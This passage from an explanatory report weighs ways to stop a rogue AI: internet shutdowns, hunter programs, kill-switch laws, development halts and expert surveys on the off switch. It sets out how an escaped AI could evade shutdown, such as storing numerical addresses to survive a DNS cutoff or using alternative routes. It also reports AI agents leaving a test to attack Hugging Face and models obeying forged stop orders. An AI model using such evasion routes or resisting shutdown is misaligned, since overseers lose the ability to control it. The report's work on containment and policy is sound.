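A global internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. Engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, so it has few central points that anyone could switch off. Vermeer considers three ways to shut it down.

Governments could target the routing system, which networks use to share lists of the addresses they can reach. If all the large companies that run the internet's backbone withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change. A capable AI might also find other routes through smaller networks.

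The domain name system, which translates website and other names into numerical addresses, is an easier target. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, the top level of the system. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Shutting down the root servers would have no immediate effect because other computers keep copies of the information, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. But the names exist for people's convenience. An AI could store the numerical addresses and use those instead, so the shutdown might inconvenience people far more than the AI.

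The remaining approach is to disconnect the cables. More than 1,000 exchange points connect networks to each other, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, because it is so concentrated. But Vermeer considers complete disconnection physically impossible on any useful timescale. It would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private links and satellites would still carry some traffic.

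Even if a shutdown worked, it would contain the AI without removing it. People would still have to find every copy and coordinate the search without the internet. If they missed one and then restored the connections, that copy could start spreading again.

A slow or partial shutdown could still help. An AI that depended on high-speed links between its copies would lose some of its abilities, and people might gain time to remove it from the most important machines. The benefit would depend on whether people or the AI used the delay better.

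### Programs built to fight a rogue AI

Vermeer also considers two kinds of program that could spread through computer networks to fight a rogue AI. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up their computing power, leaving less for the AI. The other, a "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Digital vermin would need to break into computers and keep changing fast enough that the rogue AI could not wipe them out. Ideally, they would include a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but the AI might find and use it. Vermeer suggests that developers might leave out the switch if stopping the AI mattered more than recovering afterwards.

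A hunter AI would need to hack well enough to defeat the rogue AI while remaining under human control, and Vermeer doubts that it could do both. Restrictions that keep it under control might make it too weak, but without them it might become a second rogue AI. Its developers would have to solve the shutdown problem for the hunter when someone had already failed to solve it for the rogue AI.

The hunter would have an important advantage because its operators could give it whole data centres to run on. The rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered machines while their owners tried to remove it. If ability depends mainly on computing power, this advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunter.

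Vermeer considers programs of this kind more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. They are more promising against an AI that is no more capable than the best systems people still control. If the rogue AI were the only superintelligence, a weaker program hunting it would have to win by having more resources.

Vermeer suggests starting with a hunter, then shutting down the internet, and using an electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. But these measures could interfere with each other. An internet shutdown would also stop the hunter from reaching infected machines, and a pulse could destroy the data centres the hunter ran on. He concludes that even the combination might not be enough, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore essential.

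### What each measure would cost people

Every step outward from a single operator's machines affects more people who have nothing to do with the AI.

| Where the copies are | What could stop them | Main obstacles | Likely harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator's machines | The operator shuts them down | Overlooked copies, or an unwilling operator | Customers lose a service |
| Several known sites | Orders to data centres and network companies, or power cuts | Slow courts, backup power, foreign governments, and copies that move first | Everyone else who uses those sites loses service, perhaps including hospitals |
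| Unknown sites worldwide | Programs that hunt the AI | The hunter may lose, or escape control itself | Damage to ordinary computers, and possibly a second rogue AI |
| Unknown sites worldwide | An internet shutdown | Alternative routes, and copies that survive it | Disruption of payments, emergency services, industry and communications |
| Unknown sites worldwide | Electromagnetic pulses | Shielding, limited coverage and retaliation | Long blackouts, and possibly nuclear war |

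*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. An AI running at several known sites would usually belong in the first group. An AI running at unknown sites could belong in either, and people might not know which until they had already made large sacrifices trying to regain control.

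Whether a measure is worth the harm it causes depends on how likely extinction is and how much the measure would reduce the risk. Suppose that electromagnetic pulses would kill one billion of the world's eight billion people and halve the chance of extinction. Counting only people alive today, the attack would save lives on average if the chance of extinction without it was above about 22 per cent. If the attack reduced that chance by a tenth instead, the threshold would be about 59 per cent. Vermeer's doubts about whether the pulses would work are therefore reasons to demand much stronger evidence of danger before using them.

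The threshold is far lower for a less destructive measure. If an internet shutdown killed ten million people and halved the chance of extinction, it would save lives on average whenever that chance was above about 0.25 per cent. These death tolls are invented. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept either measure at a lower risk. The same shutdown would do more harm than good against a disaster that would kill five million people, even if it was certain to work.

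Preparing before a crisis can reduce the harm a shutdown would cause. The participants in RAND's exercises wanted more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. Gruetzemacher argues that the possibility of an irreversible loss of control calls for immediate investment in resilience, to limit what an AI could attack. If hospitals, water companies and food suppliers could work for several weeks without the internet, fewer people would die in a shutdown, and a government could justify ordering one earlier and on weaker evidence.

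## Laws that would require a kill switch, and proposals to halt development

A government that wants a dangerous AI system shut down also needs the legal power to order it. In early December 2026, neither federal nor California law required AI developers to maintain a kill switch. California's legislature had passed such a bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, and a federal bill was pending in Congress.

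### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every copy or modified version the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write down when it would order a full shutdown, and to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure.

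The duty would have applied before a model became dangerous, which would have helped if a company failed to notice the danger. But it covered only what the developer controlled. If thieves had copied the weights to their own server, the developer could have completed a full shutdown, as the bill defined it, while the stolen copy kept running. The bill would have required developers to report thefts and escapes of weights that raised the risk of severe harm, but it would not have required anyone to stop the copies.

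Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might falsely reassure the public. The hypothetical model with 100 billion weights in the previous section took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, about a seventeenth of the threshold, so the bill would not have required its developer to have a kill switch, whatever the model could do. A threshold based on a model's abilities would avoid this problem, but regulators can test abilities only after training, whereas they can estimate the amount of computation before training starts.

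### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". But the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so its sponsors had probably been working on it already.

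The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users' access and suspend particular accounts. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and could include milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

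The department could issue an emergency order after any of these incidents:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something that its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining access to its own weights without permission.

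Only the second requires anyone to have suffered harm, so the department could act before a disaster. But it would still have to determine that an incident had occurred, and a forecast of one would not be enough.

An order would work as follows.

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, which may mean a complete shutdown.
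3. The company carries out the order, preserves the weights and records, notifies users and confirms that it has complied.
4. The department checks this by audit, inspection or other means, and reports to Congress.
5. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. This would avoid some of the delay involved in cutting a data centre's power through the courts, as long as the company was willing and able to obey. The maximum fine for disobeying is $20 million a day. In the earlier invented example, a week's shutdown cost a company $700 million, or $100 million a day, so paying the maximum fine would cost a fifth as much as obeying. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and the company would find it harder to treat a court order as a business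 expense.

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could matter a great deal, because developers are most likely to first see dangerous behaviour during tests. It is unclear whether the exclusion would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began during tests of hacking ability. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it does not define structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that the test was still under way.

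The revenue threshold leaves another gap. The mid-sized firm in the Brown University white paper, whose adapted agent broke into hospitals, would probably be too small for the bill to cover, as would a laboratory that kept its only powerful system for its own use. The department could change the definitions and would have to update them every year.

In August, Rep. Ted Lieu said that further hacks by AI agents had made the bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

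### California's second attempt

Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, when he signed an executive order on AI safety. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the measures he wanted agencies to consider had been in the bill he vetoed. The order gave state agencies until 16 November to report on whether a kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026), but did not impose one. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the order also asked them how an independent organisation could keep verifying that the switch worked.

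The resulting recommendations go further than the 2024 bill, which left the shutdown decision to the developer. Under the new plan, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that this power would apply when a company refused to contain its system. Developers would have to demonstrate that they could shut down their models, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

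The power to compel companies that refuse to stop their AI agents would not have helped much in July. OpenAI was not refusing, but it took nine days to connect its agents with the attack. Independent evaluators might have noticed sooner, but they may not want to upset the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The panel suggested that state officials consider assigning auditors themselves. It also suggested that the state license auditors and withdraw the licences of any that were not independent enough.

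None of this is law. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) explains that every bill from the last session lapsed on 30 November. The new legislature meets briefly on 7 December, then adjourns until 4 January, when Xavier Becerra replaces Newsom as governor. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that lawmakers have already drafted bills and that Newsom plans another executive order so agencies can start preparing before the bills pass. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

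### The European stop button

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

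The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as hiring, policing or running power grids. A program that ranks job applicants therefore needs a stop button, while a far more capable general model may not if nobody uses it for one of these purposes. Separate rules for general models let the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but taking a model off the European market does not stop the developer from running it internally.

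| Measure | Who could order a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | The developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer or the Department of Homeland Security | Not passed |
| California's November recommendations | The developer or, if it refuses, the state | Bills drafted |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | In law, but not yet in application |

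### Objections to a compulsory switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use the House bill quickly enough against a hacking incident. He thought it "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". An administration could, for instance, threaten to shut down the system of a company it disliked. The bill's requirements for an incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress offer some protection, as does the right to go to court. But the court's review would come after the company had switched its system off.

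The government can already block access to AI models without a kill switch law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu argues that the government needs clear authority and procedures for shutting down rogue models. A law that says when officials may act could also make it easier to challenge them when they overstep.

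Attackers could also abuse a switch by sending forged orders to stop, which Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed in Biyani and colleagues' tests. The House bill reduces this danger because the department could not trigger a shutdown itself. Officials would have to order the company to act, and its staff would have to confirm that the order was real. Hackers, and possibly the AI, could still attack the company's own controls. Rob Wiblin, who supports California's plan, says in his podcast episode *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that it would require kill switches that a company's own AI systems could not compromise. Nobody has shown how to guarantee that a switch would be secure against a superintelligence.

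Thierer also fears that companies would do no more than meet the government's standard, which would create a "false baseline of safety". Newsom expressed a similar worry in his veto. Regular independent tests of the switch would make false reassurance less likely, but they would mostly show that a company could stop the copies it knew about. Vermeer and others doubt that any single switch could reach the rest. Supporters can accept this, because the House bill would require each company to have control only over its own systems. Such control would help with incidents like those of 2026 but would do little against an AI that had already escaped.

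President Trump objects to regulation more generally. He has dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy" and urged American companies to stay ahead of China. His claim that people will always have "a little gear" to stop AI would be more plausible if the law required companies to build one. Competition with China is a weaker reason to oppose a kill switch than to oppose a halt, because a company that maintains a switch can keep developing its models at nearly full speed until someone uses the switch.

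A law in one country still cannot bind developers everywhere. Wiblin replies that many of the leading companies are in California and could not move all their researchers elsewhere within months, and that the state can, within limits, regulate companies that do business there. He considers a court challenge a bigger risk to the plan than a federal law overriding it. This addresses companies that might leave, but a foreign laboratory with no business in California could ignore the state's laws, as could anyone running a stolen copy of an AI system abroad.

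### Stopping before a dangerous system exists

Kill switch laws mostly deal with systems that already exist. Some researchers would instead halt development before that point, because people cannot lose control of a system that nobody has built. The machines that train a model are also easier to find than those that run it, since a training site draws far more power than a single running copy of the model.

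California's panel proposed a limited measure of this kind, a state cap on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. According to Wiblin, the cap would limit how much computing power a company could devote to having AI systems do AI research. He thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible by the summer of 2027 and make progress up to 20 times as fast. If progress became ten times as fast, AI would advance as much during the six months a legislature spent on a bill as it now does in five years. His dates are uncertain, but if he is right, rules written after the acceleration began would probably be too late.

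In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities rather than halt development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, The Korea Times reports. A slower pace would give researchers more time to make systems safe, but companies would still eventually build the dangerous ones.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They propose that countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to restrict dangerous AI development and use around the world. Countries would then use it to carry out a "Halt", an internationally coordinated stop to work on the most advanced AI. Governments that are not yet willing to halt development could therefore start by building the Off Switch.

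Any such halt would need several kinds of monitoring and enforcement, and countries or companies could try to evade each of them.

| What governments would have to do | How they might do it | How somebody might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Track sales from the few firms that make advanced chips | Smuggling, or using chips sold before tracking began |
| Check what the chips are doing | Inspect data centres and measure their power use | Disguising training as ordinary work, or dividing it among small sites |
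| Limit research on cheaper training | License laboratories and protect whistleblowers | Working in small private groups |
| Deal with countries that refuse | Sanctions, export bans or, in the end, force | Building their own chip industry, or threatening retaliation |

The chips are the most promising place to start, because making them requires rare equipment and expertise. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Such a concentrated industry is much easier to monitor than software, which anyone can copy.

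*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) proposes that rival powers, including the United States and China, set up a "symmetric international off-switch" that could quickly deactivate AI systems everywhere if extinction seemed imminent. The symmetry is meant to make agreement easier, since no country would have to switch off its systems while its rivals kept theirs running. Cloud companies would need to know who their customers were, which would also help to enforce a halt. But because the switch would have to stop systems that were already running, it would, like any other off-switch, have trouble reaching copies that nobody knew about.

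### Deterrence instead of a treaty

Countries might restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state that saw a rival racing towards AI dominance would have reason to sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. A state could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would try for dominance.

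In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that this would produce stability. The comparison with nuclear weapons is strained. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice. A state that planned to sabotage a rival's AI project would have to strike before the project succeeded, relying on what its spies could learn about the rival's software. It might strike too late, or strike too soon and start a war over an ordinary data centre.

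Sabotage is also more effective against buildings than against files, since a missile could destroy the site where a model was trained, but the developer might have stored the weights elsewhere. A state that expected an attack would have strong reason to copy the weights and hide its computers, which would make its AI harder for anyone, including its own government, to shut down later. The threat of sabotage might still slow development or lead a government to prefer a treaty with inspections.

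### Whether a halt would work

The argument for a halt depends on governments starting it before anyone builds a dangerous system, detecting most serious cheating, and continuing it until researchers know how to build safe systems. The halt would also have to do no more harm than it prevented.

Verification looks feasible at first, because secretly training a large model on a small number of chips is slow. The hypothetical model with 100 billion weights took 10,000 chips about 17 days to train. A secret site with 1,000 of the same chips would need almost six months and draw a megawatt throughout, and one with 100 chips would need nearly five years. Inspectors could therefore miss a few small sites and still prevent most dangerous training.

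This gets harder as training takes less computation. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance with language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, the same job would need about 1/180 of the computation, and 55 chips could finish it in 17 days. Inspectors would then have to look for a few racks of machines instead of a large data centre. A halt would probably slow this trend by ending the large experiments that contribute to it, but governments would still have to keep lowering the legal limit on training, and perhaps restrict research into efficiency. Restricting research is more intrusive than banning large data centres, and such a ban is easier to enforce.

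An authority able to find and stop any large computation would have a great deal of power. Whoever controlled it could exempt their own military, spy on competitors or keep out newcomers. To limit such abuse, inspectors from rival countries could watch each other, as they do under some arms treaties, and might need to agree before granting an exemption. Barnett and Scher list permanent authoritarian rule among the dangers of advanced AI, and they think a race led by the United States also carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. People who reject a halt because it concentrates power therefore need to consider how power would be distributed without one.

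An easily overlooked drawback of a halt is that it would delay the good that more capable AI might do. Suppose such AI would prevent 5 million deaths a year, and a halt delays it by ten years. The delay would result in 50 million deaths that the AI would have prevented. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the halt would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. These figures are invented, but with any similar ones, a person who thinks extinction fairly likely would accept the halt, while a person who puts the risk at one in a thousand would not. Both should want the halt to allow narrower systems, such as those that design drugs, since these could deliver some of the benefits in the meantime.

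Postponing the danger by ten years would substantially lower the chance of extinction only if researchers used the time to learn how to build systems that accept shutdown or have good goals. They would have to learn this largely from the weaker models that already exist.

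## What surveys of experts show

The case for a halt depends on how likely extinction is, and it would be much weaker if people could simply switch off a dangerous system. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about extinction several times. Field (2025) also asked them about switching AI off in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*.

### How many experts trust the off switch

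Field invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 of them (about 10 per cent) replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field drew the statements from the most common objections in 42 interviews with AI experts, so the argument about switching off is evidently popular among experts too.

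Thirty-five per cent of respondents agreed with the statement. The average rating was 2.76, a little below the neutral 3, and ratings varied more than for any of the other eight statements. The table uses Field's definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence), which is AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Group | Average rating of the off-switch statement |
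|---|---|
| All respondents | 2.76 |
| AI safety researchers | 1.29 |
| Academic researchers | 2.93 |
| Industry professionals | 2.71 |
| People who want AGI soon | 3.4 |
| People who never want AGI | 1.8 |

Safety researchers rejected the statement most firmly, but Field puts them at only 9.3 per cent of respondents, or about ten people out of 111. Probably only seven of them rated the statements, because all nine of the group's averages are whole numbers divided by seven (1.29, for example, is 9/7). Seven ratings that add up to 9 cannot include a 4 or a 5, so none of the seven agreed that AIs can always be turned off.

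The gap between safety researchers and academics is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few respondents. But most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, England, and may have shared views less common elsewhere in the field. The gap between academics and industry professionals is small enough that it could be due to chance.

About nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, so the 111 who did were not a random sample. Field suspects that people already interested in AI safety were more likely to answer, in which case the true share of experts who trust the off switch may be higher than 35 per cent. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could lie between about 26 and 44 per cent.

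### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

People who agreed that AIs can always be turned off also tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that warnings of catastrophe are generally overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. In the rival view, AI is an uncontrollable agent. People who held that view expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

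These are tendencies, and a person can consistently take one belief from each side, such as expecting an advanced AI to resist shutdown but fail. Fifty-one per cent of respondents thought that drives for self-preservation would emerge.

Respondents who knew more about AI safety research were less confident that AI systems could be shut down. Field asked how familiar they were with scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew at least a fair amount about it, 15 per cent agreed that AIs can always be turned off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the main theoretical reason to expect AI systems to resist being shut down. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with this research rather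 than from disagreement with it.

Only about 26 people knew scalable oversight well enough to be counted, and about four of them agreed with the statement. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26, then four of the other 19 agreed, or 21 per cent. That is still well below 41 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance in a group this small.

Even a firm correlation would not show which came first. Reading about safety may lead people to doubt that an off switch would work, or those who already doubt it may choose to read about safety. Others may have encountered the arguments early, found them weak, and never learned the field's vocabulary.

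Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped to separate these explanations. Respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three warned about advanced technology, one each by the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Stuart Russell. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Ratings barely changed, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the texts. The small shifts he describes were towards greater concern about catastrophic risk in general, not about the off switch.

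This is some evidence that a single short text does not change minds. But only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also did not test the effect of years of study.

A person needs more than knowledge of the safety literature to judge whether an off switch would work. Whether a shutdown could reach every copy of an AI system depends on network engineering, computer security, electricity supply and law, and an expert in training neural networks may know little about any of them. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as saying that AI researchers are typically experts in one branch of their subject, and that a software developer is not necessarily a security expert.

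### What people were agreeing to

Because the statement includes the word "always", a researcher who thinks shutdown would work 99 times in 100 should disagree with it, and so should one who thinks it would never work. Both might choose "strongly disagree", even though they have very different views of how much protection an off switch offers.

"Our AIs" is also ambiguous. A respondent may have pictured the chatbots of the time, which their operators can switch off, or a future superintelligence. A stolen copy of an AI, or an AI built by another country, might not count as "ours."

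The statement also concerns only what people *can* do. Someone who worries, as Wiener did, that people would notice the danger too late could agree that the switch works and still expect a catastrophe. The 35 per cent figure is therefore not the share of experts who think shutdown would prevent extinction. The other 65 per cent do not all think it would fail, since some chose the neutral answer.

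Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent wrote "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly". Another said it was the idea that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films. All the respondents answered before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which may have changed some minds in either direction.

### Estimates of extinction

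AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs much larger surveys but approaches the subject less directly. Since 2016, it has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them.

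In the main question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. Portfolio reports a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent in the new edition.

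The median doubled, which makes the change look larger than it was. People favour round numbers when estimating probabilities, such as 5 and 10 per cent, so a median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. In the new edition, 51 per cent of researchers gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, just enough to put the median there, and the mean rose by about two percentage points.

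The 2016 survey used a different question, about the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was also 5 per cent. Half of the researchers thought it unlikely that the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was broadly correct, and 29 per cent thought it likely. These answers are relevant to how much time people would have to react, but they are now ten years old.

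AI Impacts has also asked some researchers specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. In 2023 the median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the general question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The two figures are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered the two versions, which may explain part of the gap, but naming a cause probably also made the outcome easier to imagine. For the latest edition of the survey, Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2 per cent for three versions of the question combined, but gives no separate figure for inability to control.

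None of these questions is about whether people could shut down a dangerous system. Each researcher's estimate reflects some opinion about that, but nobody can infer the opinion from the estimate alone. For example, two researchers could both put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent but disagree about whether a shutdown would work. One might be certain that an AI will try to kill everyone, but think people have a 90 per cent chance of switching it off. The other might think there is only a 10 per cent chance that an AI will ever try, but that no shutdown could stop it.

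The main question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an earlier forecasting tournament that asked about extinction alone. It arrived at a chance of about 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The lower figure may reflect the narrower question, the time limit or the choice of participants.

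### How far to trust the estimates

Small changes in a question's wording can change experts' answers a lot. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. The two outcomes sound nearly the same, and Portfolio reports that the survey team cannot fully explain the 56-year difference. Researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction may also depend heavily on wording.

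A critic in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival. A separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, described in Portfolio, gives this objection some support. The researchers could name any concern, and only 3 per cent gave existential risk as their main one. But the two results measure different things and neither refutes the other, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about disinformation.

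The results depend at least as much on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample.

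Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown experiment with maths problems, has interviewed people from those companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade acknowledges that its sample is not representative, because it found people through its own contacts and many worked on safety teams.

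No expert has a record of correct predictions about human extinction or about AI that surpasses people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) considers this the most important weakness of expert surveys on advanced AI, because nobody can check whether events that experts call 10 per cent likely happen 10 per cent of the time. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and other experts in November 2026, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. One group said that too little was known to make an estimate. Others called the risk low, while three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent.

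### What experts think people should do

Experts' opinions of particular policies could show whether they expect a kill switch to help. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 experts in the United States to rate 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the others' views.

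Their summary includes no rating of a kill switch or any other shutdown measure. The closest results are about compulsory rules in general. The panel found mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising, and preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. It might have rated a compulsory kill switch poorly too, but it was judging whether policies were desirable and feasible, so a low rating would not have meant that the switch itself would fail. The experts answered in January and February 2025, well before the attack on Hugging Face and the bill that followed it.

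*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger Delphi study, had 272 participants. IDM reports that they considered 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Either more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so the study bears more on lesser catastrophes than on extinction. When the experts assumed that people would take cost-effective precautions, five kinds of risk stayed above 10 per cent, including weapons and cyberattacks.

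For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when governments would restrict a dangerous model, which bears on premise 3. The forecasters who expected early action thought models were already dangerous enough, and pointed to the European Union's new powers over general models. Those who expected late action argued that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its release. Neither group predicted whether a restriction would work.

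The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, after the summer's incidents. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary pause, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34 per cent preferred slower progress and the same share preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted between the two surveys, but their questions and samples are too different to measure the change.

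The largest group of Cybernews respondents, 37.9 per cent, named malicious use by people, rather than an AI that nobody could stop, as the chief danger of the next ten years. The respondents were more alarmed about self-improving AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible, and 33.3 per cent somewhat plausible, that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

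### What the public thinks

Polls of the general public are evidence of what voters fear and would support, but not of whether a shutdown would work. Most of the recent American polls took place in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face were in the news, so some of the concern may fade.

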